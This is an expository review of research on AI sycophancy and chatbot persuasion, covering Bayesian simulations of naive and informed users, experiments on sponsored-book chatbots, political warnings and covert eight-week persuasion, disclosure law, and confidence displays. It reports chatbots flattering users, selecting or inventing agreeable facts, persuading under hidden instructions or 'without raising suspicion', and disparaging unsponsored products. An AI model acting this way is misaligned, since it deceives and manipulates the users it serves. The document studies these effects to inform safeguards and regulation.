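
The researchers tested one sycophantic chatbot that could invent facts and another that could only choose among true ones.

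A single round can be worked out by hand. Each fact is a 1 with probability 3/5 if the hypothesis is true and 2/5 if it is false. The user starts out 50% confident in the hypothesis and expresses doubt. Suppose the chatbot is truthful but always picks the fact most agreeable to the user, and it reports a 0.

A naive user thinks the chatbot chose the fact at random. A random fact is a 0 with probability 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, so her belief falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40.

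An informed user knows that the chatbot would have reported a 0 unless both facts were 1s. Both are 1s with probability 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.16 if it is false. The chance of hearing a 0 was therefore 0.64 if the hypothesis is true and 0.84 if it is false, so her belief in it falls only to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.84) = 0.43. If the chatbot had reported a 1 despite her doubts, she would have known that both facts were 1s, and her belief would have risen to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

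If the chatbot invents agreeable facts at will, it reports a 0 whatever the truth is. A user who knows this learns nothing from the report and stays at 0.50.

| What the user thinks the chatbot does | Belief after a 0 | Belief after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fact at random | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Always reports the most agreeable true fact | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Always reports an agreeable fact, true or invented | 0.50 | Never happens |

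When the informed user hears a selected truth, she still moves about two-thirds as far towards doubt as the naive user. She is right to do so, because a 0 is still weak evidence against the hypothesis. A user who is influenced by a chatbot after a warning therefore isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Knowing about the bias helps her most when the chatbot contradicts her.

Sycophancy also can't push the informed user's belief in a predictable direction. Before the report arrives, she has a 74% chance of hearing a 0 and a 26% chance of hearing a 1, so her average belief afterwards is 0.74 × 0.43 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.50, which is where she started. The naive user's average drops to 0.45. The informed user learns slightly more than she would from an impartial chatbot, because the agreeable one looks at both facts before choosing. When the hypothesis is true, her belief rises to 0.526 on average,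 compared with 0.520 for a user who hears one fact picked at random.

### A hundred rounds

A naive user's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Once her belief in the hypothesis has fallen to 0.40, she voices doubt 60% of the time, which makes the chatbot more likely to give her another 0. When she has received twelve more 0s than 1s, she is over 99% sure that the hypothesis is false.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations, with 10,000 runs for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With a chatbot that could invent facts, this happened to half of naive users at π = 1, and at π = 0.1 it still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it remained higher than with an impartial chatbot.

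People can behave much like the naive user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with an AI supplying further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence in their guesses rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the AI gave random even numbers instead, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. People did about as badly as with the ordinary chatbot (8.4% found the rule) when the chatbot was instructed to pick examples that fitted both the rule and their guess, although its examples were all valid. Nobody warned the participants, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped.

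The informed user in the simulations knows how the chatbot chooses its reports but not the value of π, and at first she considers every value equally likely. She infers π during the conversation, since a sycophantic chatbot keeps changing sides when she does. This knowledge greatly reduces the rate of confident false belief. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* notes that the chart for informed users stops at 1.5%, while the chart for naive users runs to 60%. When the chatbot can invent facts, the rate for informed users stays significantly above the impartial level for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declines once π reaches about 0.6, because the user quickly notices how often the chatbot agrees with her and stops believing its reports.

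The remaining effect is small, though with 10,000 runs even a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant. Bayes' rule limits how large the effect can get. A user with a correct picture of the chatbot should be wrong no more than 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. Her rate of confident false belief, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible, therefore can't go much above 1%, however long she talks. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her picture of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues answer, correctly, that even a tiny increase could harm many people when a billion use chatbots, but an ideal user is still hard to deceive.

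Selected truths mislead informed users more often than invented facts do. When the chatbot can report only true facts, these users become confident in a false belief more often than they would with an impartial chatbot, for every π from 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection leaves fewer statistical traces than invention. The worked example suggests another reason. A user who knows that the chatbot invents its facts stays near 50%, whereas selected truths keep shifting her belief, usually towards the right answer but occasionally, by bad luck, a long way towards the wrong one. Selected truths should therefore also produce confident true beliefs more often, and counting only confident errors would make the inventing chatbot look like the better source.

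In *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026), Konigsberg repeated the simulations over 50 rounds and found that fewer than 0.2% of informed users became confidently wrong at any value of π, compared with 44.5% of naive users at π = 0.8. Each simulated user then talked to a friend for ten rounds. Compared with an impartial chatbot, a chatbot with π = 0.8 lowered the friends' average belief in the truth by 9.8 points if the user was naive and 9.4 points if she was informed. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias as naive users do.

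"Bias" may be the wrong word for what informed users pass on. When a chatbot always invents its facts, half of naive users become sure of the truth and half become sure of the falsehood, while informed users stay at 50% confidence. Both groups average 50% confidence in the truth, so on average they have equally little to teach a friend. An informed user and her friend both miss a chance to learn the truth, but neither picks up a false belief.

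### Knowing a bias exists, its direction and its size

A notice can tell users that a model is biased without telling them which way or by how much, and in the worked example this greatly changes what a rational user should believe. Suppose she voices doubt, hears a 0, and knows only that the chatbot selects true facts in a biased way. She thinks it is equally likely to favour her opinion or to oppose it. A chatbot that opposed her would report a 0 only if both facts were 0s. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of a 0 is 0.40 if the hypothesis is true and 0.60 if it is false, the same as if the chatbot had picked a fact at random. Her belief should fall to 0.40, like the naive user's.

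In this case, a perfectly rational user has no reason to discount the report, although she could work out the direction of the bias over many rounds. The warnings in the autocomplete experiment may have failed partly because they apparently didn't say which side the suggestions favored.

If the user knows that the chatbot favours her own opinion but doesn't know how often, her belief should fall to 0.42. If she knows that it always does, her belief should fall to 0.43. Knowing the size of the bias makes little difference here because even a selected fact is true. It matters more when the chatbot can invent facts. The right belief after a 0 is then 0.40 if the chatbot never favours her opinion, 0.47 if it does so half the time, and 0.50 if it always does.

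Conlon and Schwardmann also emphasise that users need to know the size of the bias. In their theoretical model, two users with opposite leanings consult an AI that has useful information but slants it towards each user's leaning. If the users expect the right amount of slant, they can recover the information, however large the slant is. Only slant they don't expect drives them apart. This fits the paper's experiment, in which the default chatbot brought people with opposite leanings measurably closer together, while an unusually sycophantic one did not. But the sycophantic chatbot also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so people may simply have learned less from it.

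### Advisers who adapt to being discounted

The bias discussed so far is fixed, but an adviser with something to gain may change what it says once people start discounting its advice. Crawford and Sobel worked out the consequences in a 1982 model of advice from a biased expert, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turns a version of their model into a test for language models.

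Suppose a hotel's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A booking assistant knows the number, but the user does not. The user wants an accurate estimate, while the assistant wants her estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount b. Both know b, and the user can't check what the assistant tells her.

She can't correct for the bias by subtracting b from whatever the assistant says. If she did, the assistant would add 2b, and she would have to subtract more. She can believe only vague statements. If b is 0.12, the assistant can credibly tell her only whether the quality is below or above 0.26. She then estimates the middle of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. For a hotel of exactly 0.26, the estimate that best serves the assistant is 0.38, which is equally far from both. The lower estimate serves it better for any worse hotel, and the higher one for any better hotel,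 so it has no reason to lie.

A larger bias leaves the user with coarser information. The assistant can credibly distinguish at most seven ranges when the bias, b, is 0.01, four when it is 0.04, three when it is 0.08 and two when it is 0.12. From 0.25 upwards, it can't credibly convey any information. The user's estimates are still right on average because she knows about the bias, but no notice, however precise, can restore detail the assistant never gave her.

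Current language models aren't strategically vague by default. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the true number, the bias and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly reported the true number plus the bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true number. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told reasoning models how many ranges the theory allowed, the models named a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages. So a company could probably build a strategically vague assistant.

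Chandra and colleagues compare their result with Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011. In one example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly to a judge who knows all this. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of those flagged are guilty, so she convicts all 60.

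The judge understands the test perfectly, but it still changes her decisions. Without it she frees 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent people, so she makes 30 mistakes either way. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the prosecutor has influenced her without leaving her worse off. The comparison with chatbots is also loose, because the judge knows exactly how biased the test is, while the informed user has to estimate π.

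In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), Cheng and Reshidi consider a company that commits to a policy for how its model reports answers. The user knows the policy but not whether the model is as reliable on her topic as the company advertises. A reliable model has good information of its own, so its answers often differ sharply from what she already thinks. A company that wants a weaker model to look reliable should therefore make it exaggerate, moving its answers further from her opinion. This holds even if she checks every answer. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, because she is less likely to check answers that agree with her.

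A user's vigilance can therefore encourage the bias she is trying to guard against. Checking all answers equally often would remove this reason for flattery, though not the reason to exaggerate. A user who knew how reliable the model was on her topic could undo the distortion completely, since the policy always turns a higher assessment into a higher answer. But she can't tell from the company's policy whether she has the weaker model.

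### What the simulations leave out

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. She certainly reasons better than they do, since she knows exactly how much each fact should count, which nobody knows about a headline or an anecdote. Praise also has no effect on her, though real conversations contain plenty of it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in its participants' logs attributed grand significance to the user. A later mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), adds a love of flattery and differences in source quality. Its simulated users can switch between two stable opinions, one of them delusional.

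In other ways, though, real people are better off than the ideal user. She hears only from the chatbot, so she can't look anything up or ask a doctor. She must also continue for all 100 rounds, even after concluding that the chatbot is unreliable. A sensible person would stop asking at that point. An ordinary user who reasons less well but checks one good source could end up closer to the truth.

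The ideal user also has to voice an opinion in every round, while a real user can ask a neutral question or argue both sides. In the worked example, suppose a user voiced doubt and then belief about the same two facts, and the chatbot always reported the fact that best matched the opinion she had just voiced. She would learn both facts. If the chatbot answered 0 both times, both facts would be 0s. If it answered 1 both times, both would be 1s, and if its answer changed, there would be one of each. She would learn less from an impartial chatbot that reported one fact at random.

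## Which disclosures reduced influence and which did not

Few users will think to argue both sides with a chatbot, so most depend on whatever notice they are given. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a campaign chatbot's persuasion by disclosing its aim and instructions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that banners about sycophancy lowered trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. Experiments on shopping, AI-written messages and partisan bias help narrow down why the effects differed.

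### Labels on products and messages

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot that recommended five books at a time and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

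One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. The other groups saw neither. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They also chose between keeping their book and taking $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the book and the $1.

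| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade, plus warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
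| Chatbot with orders to persuade without raising suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

(The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias count as zero.)

The persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices 41.2 points above chance, and the labels reduced that by 5.7 points, or about a seventh. The reduction was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The labels could have removed more than a third of the chatbot's effect, but probably not half. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers tested the unlabelled and labelled versions in separate studies, the first in January 2026 and the second in February.

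Sponsored sales fell far more when the chatbot had to hide its sales pitch than when the pitch was labelled. When it wasn't told to be subtle, the chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. When the chatbot had to avoid suspicion, it treated sponsored and other books more evenly.

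The chatbot with sponsorship labels used nearly the same tactics as the one without them, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This may be why the labels had so little effect, since a label on the promoted book doesn't alert readers to faint praise for the other four. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because the chatbot chose its tactics to suit each conversation.

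Shoppers may also have had little reason to resist the persuasion. All five books came from the closest matches to their request, and the sponsored one was no worse than the rest on average. Those who had talked to a persuading chatbot were about as willing as other shoppers to keep their book rather than take the dollar. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot influenced people, but not that they followed bad advice.

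Only a few people gave up their book when they learned about the sponsorship afterwards. The share was about the same whether or not they had seen labels, so Salvi and colleagues infer that people learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. The labelled group's low detection score is weaker evidence of this, because someone could have seen a "Sponsored" label and still not thought of the recommendations as biased.

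A notice can also fail because people never see it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that, in some groups, added personalised product mentions to its answers. For 58 of them, the page included a "Sponsored" link that opened an explanation. About half of these people noticed no advertising, and hardly anyone clicked the link. More people asked the chatbot to stop advertising.

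Without the disclosure link, people who used the GPT-4o version rated answers with advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without them. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. The disclosure lowered trust in the chatbot and made people less inclined to follow its suggestions, but Tang and colleagues relied on what people said and did not observe any purchases.

Some disclosures fail even when people notice and believe them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but the researchers attributed them to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody.

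The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support rose about equally with and without the label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some of the distrust a plainer label would have caused. The experiment took place in July 2024, and people's views of AI may have changed since.

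### Warnings about political chatbots

Warnings have had larger effects when chatbots argue about politics, but those effects have not always been helpful. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

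Before the conversation, one group read nothing. Another read a vague notice that AI models can have biases, which their developers try to correct. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources that favoured the other party. One of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

With no notice, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than the vague notice did. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell only slightly (d = −0.10), while the warning reduced the chatbot's influence by the equivalent of about d = 0.24, so a trust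 questionnaire would have understated the warning's effect.

If the economists are right, the warning left people worse informed. Among those who saw no notice, 34.4% gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. The warning gave people a reason to doubt ChatGPT but didn't help them judge whether its argument was sound. DiGiuseppe and Robison have therefore shown that a notice can greatly reduce an AI's influence while making people less likely to accept good advice.

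Their results suggest that a warning should name the direction of the bias. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a general warning worked about as well as a specific one. The general warning told people that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The specific warning also named the side this chatbot would argue for. In the experiment that compared them (1,216 people), the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the specific one by 3.5 (p = 0.86 for the difference).

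That comparison is imprecise enough to have missed a difference of about 3 points, nearly as large as the effect of the general warning alone. The chatbot also argued against everyone who had a clear opinion, so its side must have become obvious within a message or two. And one of the two vague notices raised the possibility of manipulation, while the other reassured people that developers were working on the problem.

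People can also recognise persuasion and still change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

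Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert argument had a statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

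Much of the covert campaign's weakness seems to come from how rarely and briefly the chatbot could argue, so the result doesn't mean that being open makes a chatbot more persuasive. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. When the subject came up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar hidden instructions, and the participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations.

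Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a control chat about autumn for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias. It still changed their opinions a lot, even though they could see what the chatbot was doing. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but the experiment didn't compare people who had a warning with people who had none, so it can't show how much a warning would have helped. The covert chatbot seemed slightly more biased to its users than an unmodified one did, and they were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much.

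### Three explanations

The table lists the experiments that tested notices about an AI's identity, bias or purpose.

| Experiment | What the notice disclosed | What the AI could influence | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it was an AI | Support for a policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim, side and method, and its orders to hide the aim | Support for a policy | Persuasion fell by about half |
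| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* | That AI can have orders to persuade, with or without the side | Political opinions | Persuasion fell by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | A bias against the user's party | Mistaken economic beliefs | Persuasion fell by 23–28% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | That an AI wrote the message | Support for a policy | None detected |
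| Ibrahim and colleagues | That it may agree with users who are wrong | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | No reliable change |
| Marvel and Ju | A warning label on sycophantic AI | Overconfidence in political discussions | No reduction, according to Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | That the writing assistant was biased | Opinions on the public issue people wrote about | No reduction detected |
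| Röttger and colleagues | How AI tends to change writers' apparent views or style | Whether writers kept the AI's text | No significant change |
| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot would promote products, and which ones | Choice of book | Fell by about a seventh, not significant |
| Tang and colleagues | That answers contained advertising | Opinion of the chatbot | Trust fell, but half noticed no advertising |

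Perhaps a notice works only if it tells people something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their identity label failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. But Gallegos and colleagues' label changed most people's beliefs about who wrote the message without making it less persuasive. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Sponsorship must also have been news to many of the book buyers, because only 22.3% of those who talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot noticed any bias.

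A disclosure probably reduces influence only if it gives people a reason to doubt what they are reading. Learning that an AI wrote an argument gives them little reason to doubt it if the argument cites evidence that would be just as good coming from a person.

Another explanation is that a notice must name the direction of the bias, but the evidence for this is mixed. It fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's comparison and the autocomplete experiment, in which people apparently learned that the assistant was biased but not which way. Even a perfectly rational user can't discount a bias without knowing its direction. However, the general warning about AI persuasion reduced influence without naming a side. The "Sponsored" labels identified the exact books the chatbot was pushing, and the sycophancy banner told users that the chatbot might agree with them, but neither had a clear effect on influence.

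The subject may matter too. All three experiments in which a notice clearly reduced influence were about public issues, while several in which it failed were about people's own conduct, writing or purchases. The autocomplete experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because its warnings didn't stop the suggestions from shifting people's opinions on public issues such as fracking and the death penalty. Marvel and Ju's results, which came from political discussions, don't fit either.

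Whether the AI argues against the user's existing view may matter more than whether the topic is political. In the experiments where notices worked, the chatbot usually argued against something the user already believed, so a warned user had a position to defend. By contrast, a flattering chatbot agrees with the user, and a book buyer usually has no favourite to defend. Autocomplete fits this explanation less well because the assistant supported one side whatever the writer believed. However, its arguments continued the writer's own sentences, so they may not have felt like opposition.

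Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data also raise a difficulty for this account. If people resist mainly to defend an existing opinion, the disclosure should have made opponents of a policy argue back more than supporters. The chatbot talked to both groups, and the researchers found no sign that the disclosure's effect on counterarguing depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand.

Two conditions together fit these results better than any single explanation. In each experiment where influence clearly fell, the notice gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot's motives or loyalties, and in at least two of the three, most people held an opinion that the chatbot argued against. The identity labels gave no such reason, and the book buyers had few existing opinions to defend. But a pair of conditions that fits is easy to find after seeing the results, and these experiments also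 differed in their models, measures and wording. A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argued against their opinions or one that agreed with them, and show the same warning to half of each group.

The successes and failures are also less distinct than they appear in the table. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The interval for the "Sponsored" labels runs from a small increase in the chatbot's effect to a reduction of about 37%. The warning and the labels could therefore be equally effective, even though only the warning's result was statistically significant.

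The evidence on identity labels is much firmer. The largest reduction within Gallegos and colleagues' interval is 1.7 points, from an effect of nearly 10 points, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test also ruled out a large effect from the labels.

### What the law requires

Most current disclosure rules for chatbots concern whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know this, unless it is already obvious. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it was obvious to nearly all participants that they were dealing with an AI.

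Ibrahim and colleagues tested an identity banner and found no detectable effect. They cite California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and New York's bill S9051B, on AI features considered unsafe for minors, as examples of legislative interest in warning labels. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to repeat this at least every three hours to users they know to be minors.

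Rules requiring identity labels can still serve other purposes. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels may help people decide what to read, or slow the spread of AI-generated material. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their conclusions to direct conversations with chatbots, because people scrolling through social media may have no other way to tell that an AI produced a post. But a legislator who wants people to resist persuasion has little reason to expect an identity label to help.

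Advertising law goes further by requiring companies to reveal a commercial interest. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy, which treats advertising as deceptive if consumers can't identify it and so mistake it for independent advice. But a shop could label the sponsored product correctly while its chatbot talked down all the others. Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the chatbot would keep most of its effect on sales despite the label.

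The disclosure that worked best for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is closer to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose its audience must also explain the main criteria. The rules don't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose them as a model because they cover who is trying to persuade people and how.

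Even a well-designed disclosure of intent may not work well for shopping, where people often have no prior opinion to defend. Changing how the chatbot describes products may reduce its influence more. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people bought sponsored books 34.4 percentage points less often when the chatbot listed those books first but described every book neutrally than when it tried to persuade them. This reduction was about six times as large as the one from adding labels. The researchers suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, restrict the persuasive techniques a shopping chatbot may use, or submit its instructions to independent audit.

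Xu and colleagues designed a system to separate advertising from the model's answer. The model first writes its answer without any advertising. The system then runs an auction and inserts pre-written advertisements between parts of the answer. It can mark the advertisements clearly, and a reviewer can check them in advance. Because the model doesn't write the advertisements, it has no sponsor to favour when it describes the alternatives. They tested the auction and how well the advertisements matched the surrounding text, but not whether users made better choices.

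Regulators would still need a way to catch companies that broke such rules. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers shift. Auditors could similarly test a shopping chatbot by changing which product is sponsored and seeing whether the chatbot's descriptions change.

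## Do confidence displays help users tell good advice from bad?

An audit can reveal that a chatbot favours a sponsor, but users still have to decide whether to follow each answer. A confidence display could help them tell right advice from wrong because, unlike a general notice, it changes from one answer to the next.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. This second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. But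 the pilots could see whether a response had worked, which chatbot users often can't.

### What makes a confidence score calibrated

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Working alone, its user would get half of any group of these questions right. The model gets 72 of 80 right on topics it handles well, but only 8 of 20 on topics it handles badly. The table compares three ways of displaying its confidence. The user treats each confidence score as the chance that the answer is right, so she follows the model when the score is above 50% and otherwise answers for herself.

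| Display | Score on the 80 stronger answers | Score on the 20 weaker answers | Calibrated? | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the topic | 90% | 40% | Yes | 82 |
| Same for every answer | 80% | 80% | Yes | 80 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 70% | No | 80 |

The second display is perfectly calibrated but can't help her choose between answers. The third separates strong answers from weak ones despite its bad calibration, so she could also score 82 if she learned that 70% was a bad sign. To help users choose, a display has to give right and wrong answers different scores, and users have to know how to read those scores.

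### Scores that point the right way or the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its correctness. In their experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers counted a label as calibrated if it showed high confidence in correct advice or low confidence in wrong advice, and as miscalibrated if it did the reverse.

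People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first to their final answers when the labels were calibrated (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), and by 2 points when the labels were miscalibrated (0 to 4).

The researchers measured reliance by tracking how people's answers changed after advice. They measured automation bias by comparing how often people who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one after wrong advice with how often they stayed right. They measured conservatism bias by comparing how often people who started with a wrong answer stayed wrong after right advice with how often they corrected themselves. Both are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

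Automation bias was 0.14 with calibrated confidence labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. Conservatism bias was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones. Most people who started with the right answer therefore kept it, even when the AI was highly confident in a wrong one. Underreliance was the greater problem, because most people who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice when it was labeled low-confidence.

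The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues doesn't quite test calibration as statisticians define it. A calibrated model should be wrong one time in ten when it shows 90% confidence, but they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. When the advice is wrong, their miscalibrated cases are the ones in which the AI showed high confidence. The automation bias result therefore means that people followed wrong advice more often when the AI showed high confidence, much as Behzad and colleagues found when people guessed incomes. All participants saw confidence labels, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

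### Telling users that the scores are wrong

If a model's confidence scores are too high, users might correct for this once they know. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. All three versions of the AI were right 70% of the time, but their average confidence scores were 60% for the underconfident version, 70% for the well-calibrated one and 80% for the overconfident one.

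Participants in the first experiment judged ten practice photos without feedback. In the second experiment, participants first read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether they had got each practice photo right, and how accurate they and the AI had been overall. Everyone then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

| AI's scores | Information about them | Trust in predictions (1–7) | Switched to AI's answer | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Gain in accuracy |
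|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 5.0 | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Too low | Yes | 4.4 | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | No | 5.2 | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Well calibrated | Yes | 5.0 | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Too high | No | 5.2 | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too high | Yes | 4.4 | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

(The overreliance rate concerns switching to wrong advice, and the underreliance rate concerns not switching to right advice. The underreliance rates look high, apparently because they include right answers that people had already reached alone.)

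Without the information, people with a miscalibrated AI trusted it about as much as others trusted the well-calibrated version, and only about a quarter of them recognised the problem. With the information, about three-quarters did, and trust fell significantly in both miscalibrated versions but not in the well-calibrated one. Judged by a questionnaire, the information would therefore appear to have calibrated people's trust.

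People's decisions didn't improve, however. When the AI was overconfident, they followed less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice, and their accuracy gain did not change by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.62). When the AI was underconfident, they should have followed its advice more often than its confidence scores suggested, but they trusted it less, and no measure of reliance changed significantly.

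People seem to have trusted the AI's answers less when they should have mentally adjusted its confidence scores. The AI was equally accurate in every group, but participants who learned that its scores were wrong also doubted its predictions. The notice may have encouraged this, because its example of overconfidence was an AI whose confidence scores are 90% but which is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues also provided the notice and the feedback together, and ran the informed and uninformed groups as separate experiments, so they can't isolate the effect of the notice.

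More feedback can teach people to make the adjustment. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants learned whether they were right after each of 50 trials, but nobody told them how the scores worked.

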